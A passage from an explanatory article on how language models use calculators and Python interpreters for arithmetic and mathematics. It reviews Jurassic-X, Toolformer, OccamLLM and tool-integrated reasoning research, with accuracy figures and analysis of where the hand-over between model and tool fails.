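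After training only on questions that began "How much is", Jurassic-X handled questions phrased in other ways almost perfectly. It was less reliable when the template wasn't a question, such as "The ratio of {x} and {y} is". With that template, its accuracy on division averaged 72.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.5 percentage points across repeated training runs. A spread that wide is possible only if at least one run failed on most of these problems while others got nearly all of them right. A developer who trained the model once and tested it only on questions wouldn't know whether it would fail on prompts like this one.

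Skill at one operation carried over unevenly to the others. A model trained on addition scored 96% on subtraction and 97% on multiplication, but only 47.7% on division. One trained on multiplication scored only 48.3% on addition, and results again differed greatly between runs. When training and test used the same operation, accuracy was always above 99%.

There were 29 types of question with two operations. Karpas and colleagues trained the model on about half of them and tested it on the rest, for ten random splits. Average accuracy was above 90% for 22 of the types, but a few went badly wrong:

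| Expression | Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (A + B) × C | sum A and B and multiply by C | 28.8% |
| A + B × C | the sum of A and the product of B and C | 40.6% |
| (A − B) × C | the product of A minus B and C | 56.2% |
| A × (B + C) | A times the sum of B and C | 97.4% |
| A + B + C | A plus B plus C | 100% |

When the model had trained only on single operations, its accuracy fell to 1% on questions like the second one in the table, such as "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". The correct answer is 34, but if the model sent (2 + 4) × 8 to the calculator, it would get back 48. In training, "the sum of" had always introduced two plain numbers, never a calculation in place of one of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding questions with division instead of multiplication scored 78.4%.

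### What template questions leave out

Every question in these tests contains exactly the numbers that the calculation needs. The model doesn't have to ignore irrelevant prices or dates, convert units, or handle the lost balls and dozens that Karpas and colleagues used to explain why extraction is hard. Every question also needs the calculator, so the tests don't check whether a model would call it unnecessarily, such as when asked for the capital of France. A low score is good evidence that a model isn't ready, but these tests are a poor guide to how a high-scoring model will do with real users.

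AI21 trained Jurassic-X on more varied material than the simplest templates. A news report on its launch, *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, gives the example "how much is 5 times the ratio between 17 and 7?". But this is still a formula in words, with nothing in it besides the calculation.

More recent results suggest that word problems remain the difficult case, at least for small models. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to write out calculations for a separate, exact arithmetic procedure. On phrasings it had not seen in training, the model wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose and 96.7% of equations, but only 92.8% of word problems. After training, it also scored 5.8 percentage points lower on fresh grade-school word problems, a side effect of the kind AI21 wanted to avoid. Other developers have since built models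 that learn by themselves when to call a tool, and in one working system, a factory's data assistant, the model made up some of the arguments it passed to tools.

### How well models calculate without help

The calculator was originally added because language models couldn't do arithmetic. Karpas and colleagues expected larger models to improve but never to become as robust as a Hewlett-Packard calculator from the 1970s. Models have since improved a lot. In an interview with AIhub, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng recalled that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, whereas its successor o1 struggled only beyond nine digits. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025), no model could multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got this product and six easier ones right on all five attempts.

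The comparison between those two dates is imperfect because the test contained a wrong answer. Its author had calculated the expected product in JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers are exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion. The true product has 18 digits, so JavaScript rounded it, and a model that gave the exact answer in 2025 would have failed. JavaScript was working as specified, since its specification doesn't guarantee exact results for products that large.

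The strongest recent evidence is a comparison Mohsenvand ran on 31 October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each answered 120 multiplications of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and all three got every one right. Each model also did 100 additions of numbers with up to 1,000 digits. They made 3, 4 and 13 errors respectively, all on numbers with 300 digits or more. Most of Gemini's errors came from running out of tokens, while the other two models' errors were silent.

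These models could write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answered, which matters for multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that when researchers trained small networks of 2 to 12 layers by standard methods, none exceeded 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers. Long multiplication requires storing intermediate results and retrieving them later, and the networks had not learned to do this. A model that writes out its reasoning can store those results in the text.

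Writing out a calculation can take thousands of tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 multiplied correctly 97.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, but used 8,749 tokens per problem on average. At its lowest setting it used 21 tokens and was right 14.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a large token allowance, used 11,901 tokens and was right only 42.2% of the time. A call to `multiply` like Wittmann's takes a few dozen tokens.

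Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long reasoning "crutches", because a model with a tool has to recognise each calculation, write the call correctly and wait for the result. They would rather improve the model's own arithmetic by giving it each number as a single token made of binary digits. Small models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly with this encoding. It would avoid much of the extra work of calling a tool, but the model's arithmetic would still be a trained skill, with no guarantee of correct answers.

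### Errors that remain

When a model must answer immediately, even a strong one can fail on small numbers. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer and checked every product in order of size. The model made no mistakes up to 126 × 126, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato calls the last size without any errors the zero-error horizon. It can be far lower than the average score suggests. For example, the open model Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was 42. The horizon also changes with the wording of the prompt, so a model may still get products within it wrong if the prompt is reworded.

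Small models are much less accurate. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplications, of up to three digits by four digits, and asked for an immediate answer. Scores ranged from 25% to 61%. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave wrong answers that were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. As with Wittmann's products, a user who checks such an answer with a rough estimate will probably accept it.

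Errors in long additions follow patterns too. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers with up to 100 digits. In most errors, the model either misaligned the numbers by a few places or got a borderline carry wrong, for example by carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9. For several models, the carrying errors looked roughly independent of one another, so accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, just as an agent's accuracy falls over a series of calls.

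Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code, and this version did far better than any of the others. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly. AI21's experiments on arguments didn't examine either kind of error.

Accuracy is therefore no longer a good reason for the strongest models to delegate a multiplication of ordinary length, if they have time to reason. Delegating might even make their answers slightly worse, because handing over the numbers adds errors. But a calculator still costs less to run, and a model's own answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. A model that got 1% of products wrong would have a 30% chance of getting all 120 of Mohsenvand's multiplications right, so even a perfect score can't show that a model is as reliable as a calculator.

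Mohsenvand's own system shows that a neural network can sometimes come with a guarantee too. It does arithmetic on a worksheet, taking only three cells at a time as input, such as a carry and the two digits in a column. It outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and ordinary code writes these down and moves on. Because the network keeps no memory between steps, it can encounter only 2,446 different inputs, and a laptop can test them all in three and a half minutes. A proof in Lean shows that, if the surrounding code is correct, a network that passes this test makes no errors on numbers of any length. The method is slow, taking 7 seconds for a typical division, but it makes the network a verifiable module in much the same sense as `multiply`.

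Mohsenvand also proves a general version of the reasoning behind AI21's experiments. If a system answers a question through a series of calculations, a wrong answer must come from a calculation done incorrectly, a wrong input to a calculation, or a mistake in combining the results. The test of 2,446 views rules out only the first kind of error. It doesn't address the 7% of word problems for which the model writes down the wrong calculation.

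## Toolformer and OccamLLM, two ways to attach a calculator

AI21 could train Jurassic-X cheaply because every template question came with the correct calculation. Ordinary text has no such labels, and paying people to mark where a calculator would help is expensive. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) had a language model write its own examples of tool calls and then learn from them. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues at MIT, 2024) connected a calculator to the inside of a model, so the model never writes a call. Developers have since moved on from both systems, but whether the hand-over should be readable or compact is still unsettled.

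### How Toolformer made its own training examples

Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a collection of web text. They gave the model five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. For the calculator, the method had four steps.

1. Sampling. A prompt showed GPT-J five short passages with calculator calls written into them and asked it to add calls to a new passage. GPT-J proposed up to 10 calls at each of up to 20 places.
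2. Execution. A simple Python program ran every call and rounded the result to two decimal places.
3. Filtering. The researchers kept a call only if its result made GPT-J better at predicting the words that came next.
4. Fine-tuning. They wrote the surviving calls and results into the web text and trained GPT-J on it.

The finished model's calls worked much like Wittmann's, except that the software inserted each result into the middle of the sentence the model was writing.

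The filter relies on the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually follow. Suppose GPT-J proposes a call just before some token. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability it gives to that token, p<sub>1</sub> the probability of the next one, and so on, when some extra text z stands in front of the passage. The loss is

L(z) = −(5 ln p<sub>0</sub> + 4 ln p<sub>1</sub> + 3 ln p<sub>2</sub> + 2 ln p<sub>3</sub> + ln p<sub>4</sub>) / 15.

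Only five tokens count, so a result has to be useful almost at once. The filter keeps the call if

min(L(nothing), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ.

The margin τ was normally 1.0, but Schick and colleagues lowered it to 0.5 for the calculator because so few calls passed.

One of their example sentences is "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The useful call comes just before the 29 and divides 400 by 1,400, which gives 0.29. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the call affects only the prediction of "29":

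| Text in front of the passage | Probability of "29" | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1.00 |
| Calculator(400 / 1400) | 6% | 0.94 |
| Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29 | 60% | 0.17 |

The call scores 0.94 − 0.17 = 0.77, so it stays. The table includes the middle row because the expression alone makes a ratio easier to predict, and the filter should count only the further improvement from the calculator's result.

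If a call improves the prediction of only the first token, that token has to become about 4.5 times as likely, since e<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 4.5. A number that GPT-J already predicts with a probability above 22% can't improve that much. The filter therefore favours calls where the model is bad at predicting the number by itself.

In another passage, 85 patients made up 23% of a group, and 65% of those 85 had a heart problem. Just before the 65%, GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but this did not help predict 65. The call scored −0.02, and the filter dropped it. The prompt also had a problem with percentages, since one of its five example passages divides by "11.4%" although the calculator accepted only the four basic operators.

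The filter tests whether a result helps predict the text, not whether the calculation is right. If a passage says that 12 sweets shared among 3 children makes 4 each, and also mentions 8, the call 12 − 8 would help just as much as 12 ÷ 3. Schick and colleagues found that irrelevant results sometimes lowered the loss too. A search for "Fast train success" returned an article about a song and still scored 0.92. They suggest that a little of this noise may be useful because it makes the model less likely to follow every result blindly.

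### A small model with a calculator against a large one without

Schick and colleagues tested the model on three sets of school word problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is about 26 times as large as GPT-J.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Toolformer, calls switched off | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3 | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

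Toolformer more than doubled GPT-3's score on every test set, but the test put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers used an early version that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and they gave it no solved examples. They also generally graded the first number in its reply, which left it little room to work in steps, whereas Toolformer could do its working inside the calculator call.

The model called the calculator on 97.9% of the problems, partly because the researchers let it start a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely next tokens. It still got more than half of the problems wrong. The calculator was exact apart from rounding, so most of these errors must come from the hand-over between model and calculator, as they did in AI21's experiments. The second row of the table shows that training on text full of calculations also helped a little by itself.

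When Schick and colleagues repeated the training on four versions of GPT-2, very small models gained nothing from most tools. The tools began to help at around 775 million parameters.

With newer models, a calculator alone may not be enough for a small model to catch up with a larger one. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that on its hardest tasks GPT-5-mini scored 41.4% without tools, 48.2% with a calculator and 62.8% when it could run code. Only with code did it beat GPT-5's score without tools, which was 50.3%. GPT-5 scored 67.2% with code.

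Results on other kinds of mathematics are similar. On the 329 combinatorial problems of *MathConstraint* (2026), Python raised Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score from 18.5% to 70.5%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 66.9% without tools but below its 80.9% with Python. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) found that a computer algebra system raised every model's score, by 9.7 percentage points on average, and narrowed the gap between open and closed models.

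### What Toolformer could not do, and what replaced it

Toolformer couldn't use the result of one tool as the input to another. GPT-J had generated each call separately, so the training text contained no examples of this, and in the tests the researchers allowed only one call per question. This mattered less for arithmetic because the calculator accepted whole expressions, so the model could in principle have sent Wittmann's (6573 × 9132) × 5423 in a single call. But to answer which team a footballer plays for now, it would have needed to get today's date from the calendar and then use it in a search.

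Schick and colleagues list other limits. Whether the model made a call often depended on the exact wording of the input, and the method didn't account for the computation each call required. It also used text inefficiently, since more than a million documents yielded only 3,680 examples with useful calculator calls, or 994 at the stricter margin of 1.0.

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler filter on Llama 3 8B, a model released in 2024, keeping solutions whose final answers were correct. After training on a mixture of solutions with and without tools, the model answered 35.3% of questions about obscure facts correctly, compared with 31.6% for the original model without tools. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 61.3%, slightly below the original's 63.2%. When they trained only on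 solutions that used tools, the model used them on 75% of the GSM8K problems instead of 7%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 49%. Llama 3 could already do most of the arithmetic, so a calculator could correct few errors, while the model had many chances to misuse it.

Meta itself returned to human labels for Llama 3, which learned to use tools from human annotations and preferences, including on tasks that take several calls, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Other developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward when it does well. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found that this worked better than training on examples, particularly for smaller models. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) skips the usual first stage of training on thousands of annotated solutions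 and puts a few examples in the prompt instead. On two sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 2.9 points lower on one and 2.4 points higher on the other than a model trained with the annotations. Researchers are therefore still pursuing Toolformer's aim of doing without most human labels, although these methods no longer depend on its filter.

### How OccamLLM sets a calculator from inside the model

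Dugan and colleagues used Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and changed none of those parameters. As a language model processes text, it produces hidden states, long lists of numbers that encode information about the text so far. OccamLLM uses them to control a separate calculator called OccamNet. Before each new token, it does the following:

1. A small neural network, the decoder, reads the hidden states and sets the weights of OccamNet. These weights give a probability to each of ten operations: the four basic ones, powers, square roots, logarithms, exponentials, sines and cosines.
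2. Ordinary code copies the most recent numbers in the text into OccamNet, which applies the most probable operation.
3. Another small network, the switch, reads the hidden states and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, OccamNet's result goes into the text. Otherwise Llama writes its next token as usual.

If a user asks for 6574 × 9132, those are the two most recent numbers, and the decoder only has to choose multiplication. The product appears at the start of the reply, and Llama continues as if it had written the number. In a word problem, Llama first has to write something like "21 × 73.57 =" so that the right numbers are the most recent ones. The language model therefore still picks the arguments through its ordinary prose.

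The decoder learned from answers alone, without anyone telling it which operation to use. During training, the system draws many operations f from OccamNet's current probabilities p(f). It sets R(f) = 1 if f gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the decoder to reduce

loss = −Σ R(f) ln p(f) / Σ R(f).

This makes the operations that gave the right answer more probable. Only addition turns 6 and 7 into 13, but addition, multiplication and powers all turn 2 and 2 into 4, so the decoder needs other examples to learn the difference. The switch did need labels, so the researchers wrote 43 examples by hand to show it when to use OccamNet and when to let Llama generate the text.

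### OccamLLM's results

Dugan and colleagues tested nine operations with 1,000 problems each, using seven-digit numbers for basic arithmetic. Both versions of OccamLLM got all 9,000 right. GPT-4o averaged 39.5% without tools and got no multiplications right. When it could run code, it scored 99.8%, missing 3 of 1,800 problems. OccamLLM's perfect score puts its true error rate on such problems below about 0.03%, which is low enough for the accounting agent. But these problems were bare expressions, the easiest kind for a model to hand over to a tool.

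The claim that OccamLLM uses "more than 50x fewer" tokens comes from a comparison with GPT-4o writing code, which took more than 54 tokens per problem on average. OccamLLM had the result before Llama had written anything. Those programs are much longer than a bare calculator call like Toolformer's. In word problems the saving is also a smaller share of the total tokens, because Llama still writes out its reasoning.

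On seven sets of mathematical problems, the larger OccamLLM averaged 94.6% and GPT-4o 94.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average hides a clear pattern:

| Problems | Llama 3 8B | with OccamNet | Llama 3 70B | with OccamNet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of word problems, averaged | 91.1% | 89.2% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| MultiArith Float | 57.3% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
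| MATH401 | 60.3% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 89.5% | 76.6% |

MATH401 consists mostly of bare calculations. Dugan and colleagues made MultiArith Float themselves by putting decimals and larger numbers into existing word problems. OccamNet helped a lot on these two sets. On the other five, where the arithmetic is easy, it made both versions of Llama slightly worse on average.

### When OccamLLM picks the wrong operation

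The largest drop for the 8-billion-parameter version was on GSM8K, from 79.8% to 73.5%. Dugan and colleagues attribute much of this to the switch, which sometimes called OccamNet for calculations that OccamNet couldn't do. Suppose Llama writes "5% of 80 gives". The answer is 4, but calculating a percentage takes two operations, and this OccamNet can perform only one at a time. If the switch calls it anyway, OccamNet might multiply 5 by 80 and put 400 into the text. Similarly, for 3 + 5 + 7, it would add only the last two numbers and return 12.

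Both errors would be silent, because OccamNet always has some numbers and a most probable operation, so it always returns a result. Llama then continues reasoning from the 400. Dugan and colleagues trained the switch to leave percentages and longer sums to Llama, but it still made mistakes on wordings that its training examples didn't cover.

OccamLLM also reports that Llama sometimes added digits to a finished result, which would turn a correct 68 into, say, 684. The fix was to insert two line breaks and a full stop after every number from OccamNet.

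A larger OccamNet can combine up to three basic operations. It scored 99.9% on problems with one operation, 98.2% on two and 96.1% on three. The arithmetic is exact in each case, so the decline comes from choosing among more possible expressions.

### What an outsider can inspect

A developer can read OccamNet's weights to see which operation was selected. But those weights come from a neural network that reads hidden states, and they don't explain why it favoured one operation over another. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, is therefore only partly right when its summary of Dugan and colleagues' work says "You can see exactly which operation was selected and why". Toolformer's calls don't explain the model's choice either, but they do record it in the text.

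| What an investigator wants to know | Toolformer | OccamLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Did the calculator run? | A call appears in the text | Only if the developer logged the switch |
| Which operation did it perform? | Written in the call | Only if the developer logged OccamNet's choice |
| Which numbers did it receive? | Written in the call | The most recent ones in the text |
| Who wrote the final number? | The model, after seeing the result | Ordinary code, which inserts the result |

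Someone who has only OccamLLM's text can't tell which numbers came from OccamNet and which Llama generated itself. The text can also mislead readers about which operation was performed. In "21 × 73.57 =", Llama wrote the multiplication sign, but the decoder selected the operation, and the two could differ. A reader can check the answer by redoing the calculation, but could do the same if there were no calculator.

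Ordinary code can also check a written call before the tool runs, as in the dosing example. A developer could add a similar check between the decoder and OccamNet, but would have to build it specially. The last row of the table favours OccamLLM because code inserts the result, so the model cannot miscopy it.

Dugan and colleagues also present OccamLLM as more secure because it never runs code that a model has written. This is an advantage over a code interpreter, in line with the argument about privileges, but not over Toolformer's calculator, which can also do only arithmetic.

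*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) moves the calculator further inside the model, placing it after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. There it receives an operator and digits and feeds its result back into the hidden states. The model scored 99% on multiplications of up to five digits, compared with 22% for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can read the numbers and the operator, as in OccamLLM, but in *IGC* the model has to write the answer itself. The calculator accepts numbers only up to a length fixed in advance. For harder training examples, such as word problems, Dietz and Klakow propose labelling text with a filter like Toolformer's.

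*The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of hidden and written hand-overs. It links two copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters through their hidden states, so that one answers the user and the other operates a calculator. It compares this pair with a single copy, with the same number of adjustable parameters, trained to write its own calculator calls.

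| Test | No calculator | Hidden link | Written calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 37.7% | 95.7% | 99.98% |
| GSM8K | 50.0% | 36.2% | 49.0% |
| GSM8K with harder numbers and settings | 13.4% | 15.0% | 32.4% |

Written calls did better on all three tests and made about 200 times fewer errors on arithmetic. This model is also smaller than any that used a calculator well in Schick and colleagues' experiments, so the size limit found there no longer holds with suitable training. As Flamant and colleagues point out, a calculator call is short and easy to write down exactly, so there is little reason not to write it out.

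The result was the reverse for logic puzzles, where the tool was a solver, a program that finds the arrangement satisfying a list of clues. Two 0.6-billion-parameter models with a hidden link solved 64.7% of 1,000 puzzles, while pairs that communicated in text solved 29.3% and 31.6% in two training runs. In those two runs, the solver returned the correct table but the first model miscopied it in 91 and 66 cases respectively. Even with the hidden link, the second model writes its instructions to the solver as text. An investigator can therefore check what the solver received, but can't read the exchange between the two models that led to it.

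## What a Python interpreter adds to mathematical reasoning

Toolformer's calculator could only do arithmetic, and the basic OccamNet couldn't work out 5% of 80. A Python interpreter runs any Python program, so a model can also use it to repeat a step a million times, search through cases or solve equations. But the model has to write the program, and there are many more ways to get a program wrong than the two numbers in a call to `multiply`.

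### Programs in place of sums

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, showed a model a few word problems, each solved by a short program, and had it write a program for a new one. In one of their examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. Slightly shortened, the program is:

```python
bagels = 5
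bagel_cost = 3
answer = 23 - bagels * bagel_cost
```

The example leaves out the result, 8, because the model isn't supposed to produce it. The interpreter runs the finished program once and its output is the final answer, so the model never has to copy the number and can't get it wrong that way.

OpenAI's Codex solved 72.0% of the GSM8K word problems when it wrote programs for a Python interpreter to run, compared with 65.6% when it did its working in words. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with working in words and to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, Codex wrote nearly the same working for the large numbers as for the small ones, so most of its trouble was with the arithmetic. Python multiplies seven-digit integers exactly, so arithmetic doesn't explain the drop of about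 11 points with programs. Either Codex wrote worse programs for the altered questions, or some of those questions no longer made sense.

Descriptive variable names helped the model, even though they make no difference to the interpreter. Changing names like `bagel_cost` to single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, which is below what Codex scored when it reasoned in words.

Writing programs might help a model because it makes the model reason more carefully, or because Python runs the programs. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* and found that, for the six models they tested, almost all the benefit came from running the code. They gave the models 1,113 problems of 40 kinds, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. The models solved 17.2% in words, 17.4% when they wrote a program and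 worked out its output themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same programs. Python was right and the model wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.6%.

Newer models are better at working out what a program will do. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% when it traced its own programs and 54.0% when Python ran them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.4% and 77.5%, but those figures cover only 158 and 138 of the test's 350 problems.

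Tong and colleagues also classified the runs in which Python failed to give the right answer. In 70% of them, the interpreter executed the program correctly and reported no error, but the result was wrong. The others had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

In a safety case, the interpreter can be a verifiable module because engineers can test it against the definition of the language. But every program the model writes is a new component, usually with no specification of its own. If the model had mistakenly written `bagels + bagel_cost`, Python would still have run it. Proof-carrying code would make each program verifiable, but only if someone first specified what the program should do.

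### Answers a model can reach only with a tool

Codex wrote one program per problem without access to its output. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model alternates between writing text and running code, and can base its next step on each result. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that this lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

They call the full text of an attempt, including any tool calls and results, a trajectory. The support of a model is the set of trajectories it produces with a probability above zero for a given question. That is a very weak condition, because language models normally give even absurd tokens some tiny probability. Lin and Xu therefore also use a threshold ε and count only trajectories that are at least that likely:

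supp<sub>ε</sub>(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε },

where x is the question, y a trajectory and p(y | x) its probability. According to earlier work that they build on, reinforcement learning on text can make trajectories more or less likely but can't add any to a model's support. They argue that a tool can.

The proof uses a random function H. For each input, imagine that someone tosses a coin m times, writes down the result as a string of m bits, and returns that same string whenever the input comes up again. The question asks for H(x), and the tool can look it up. Without the tool no amount of reasoning helps, since the bits follow no rule, and a guess is right with probability 2<sup>−m</sup>. Let y* be a trajectory that contains the correct string. If the language model is otherwise the same in both cases, then

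p<sub>text</sub>(y*) = p<sub>tool</sub>(y*) × 2<sup>−m</sup>.

Suppose that m is 20 and that the model with the tool produces y* half the time. Without the tool, the probability is about one in two million. With a threshold of 1%, only the model with the tool has y* in its support. That model can also produce anything a text-only model can, by never calling the tool, so its support is strictly larger.

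The enlargement depends on the threshold. One chance in two million is above zero, so y* was already in the text-only model's support in the original sense. The threshold also weakens the last step of the proof. A model that calls its tool half the time has only half its probability left for plain text, so some trajectories may drop below 1%. The theorem describes what a system could do if it could behave in the best way for each question, but a particular trained model may lose some abilities as it gains others.

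Python doesn't contain a truly random function. The closest is SHA-256, whose 256-bit output nobody can guess. But its algorithm is public, and a model could in principle carry out every step in words. For real programs, the difficulty is how long that would take.

### A loop over ten million numbers

How many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 are divisible by 3 or 5? One line of Python checks them all:

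```python
print(sum(n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0 for n in range(1, 10_000_001)))
```

The program takes a few dozen tokens to write and prints 4,666,667. A model that checked each of the ten million numbers in words, at ten tokens per number, would need 100 million tokens. Within the 16,384 tokens that Lin and Xu allowed in their experiments, it would check about 1,600 numbers. Raising the range to ten billion numbers adds three digits to the program but makes the written check a thousand times as long.

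To turn this into a theorem, Lin and Xu group all trajectories that carry out the same algorithm into a strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one trajectory that carries it out within B tokens, counting the question, everything the model writes, and the tool's input and output. They conclude that a tool strictly enlarges the feasible support. The model can still ignore the tool, so it keeps every strategy it had without it, and once a problem is large enough, carrying out the algorithm in words exceeds the budget while the program fits.

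The printed theorem has its conditions in the wrong order. The correct statement is that for any token budget, there is a problem size that exceeds it. As printed, one problem size would have to exceed every budget, but a large enough budget exists for any size. For example, checking 1,000 numbers in words takes 10,000 tokens, so a budget of 20,000 is enough. In their proof, Lin and Xu choose the size to suit the budget, so the proof supports the corrected version.

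They also treat the work the program requires as constant, which ignores the length of the input. This hardly matters for the loop, whose only input is the upper limit, but it does for another of their examples, a system of 1,000 linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. A single line of Python solves the system, but someone must first supply a million coefficients.

Suppose each coefficient takes two tokens. For 60 equations, the coefficients take 7,200 tokens in the question and another 7,200 when the model copies them into its program, which just fits into a budget of 16,384. Solving the equations in words takes about 72,000 multiplications, which would not fit, so the model needs the interpreter. With 100 equations, the coefficients take 20,000 tokens in the question alone, and the interpreter no longer helps. A developer can avoid this problem by putting the numbers in a file for the program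 to read, which would also stop the model from miscopying them.

Running time, like token count, limits what a model can compute. A program that tries every subset of 60 objects is as short as the one above but would run for centuries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a test of very hard mathematics that allows 30 seconds for each Python call.

The theorem also compares strategies, whereas users care about solving problems. A model can't step through a loop over ten million integers in words to count the multiples of 3 or 5, but it can work out the answer in about as much text as the program would take. There are 3,333,333 multiples of 3 up to ten million and 2,000,000 multiples of 5. Adding these counts the 666,666 multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 3,333,333 + 2,000,000 − 666,666 = 4,666,667.

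Neither theorem addresses whether a model's calls are right. Suppose the model had written `range(1, 10_000_000)`. Python leaves out the last number of a range, so the program would skip 10,000,000 and print 4,666,666, with no error message. A tool makes this incorrect trajectory feasible, just as it does the correct one. With a threshold of 1%, a correct trajectory counts as part of the support even if 99 attempts in 100 go wrong, and a safety case must account for those failures.

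### What Lin and Xu measured

To test their theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reason with Python. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The score for 256 attempts is the share of problems the model solved at least once in those attempts.

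| Test | One attempt, text only | One attempt, Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts, the AIME results differ by two problems in one year and three in the other. The 512 harder problems are better evidence. With Python, 79 of them (15.4%) became solvable and 9 (1.8%) stopped being solvable. The losses don't contradict the theorem, because training can make a model abandon approaches that used to work. Some may also be due to chance.

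A model can also get a problem right by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. Getting a problem right once in 256 attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve it. One correct answer is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 it is.

A more serious problem is that the reported gains may combine the effect of Python with the effect of extra training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B on the same problems and plot its progress during training. But in the results for repeated attempts, they label the model with Python "RL trained" and the text-only model "Qwen3 8B". If those labels are accurate, the text-only model in those results did not have the extra training.

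This casts most doubt on the single-attempt scores, which reinforcement learning usually improves even without a tool. Earlier studies found that, given many attempts, the original model often overtakes a trained text-only model, so the original may be harder to beat. The 15.4% figure does not cleanly measure what Python adds, but it is better evidence than the single-attempt gain.

Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each of the 512 problems from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a textbook algorithm). Python helped most on the most computational problems, but with 256 attempts it added about 9 points even on the least computational ones. The doubt about training is stronger here, because better general reasoning would raise scores on these problems in particular.

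Their examples give a better idea of what the model does with an interpreter. One problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. It asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists. The model first reduced the geometry to an equation with one unknown, x = a/(a + b):

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

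It then wrote a program that went through all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program subtracted π from the left side and checked whether the result changed sign between the ends of an interval, since a change of sign means there is a solution in between. The program printed 940, which is correct.

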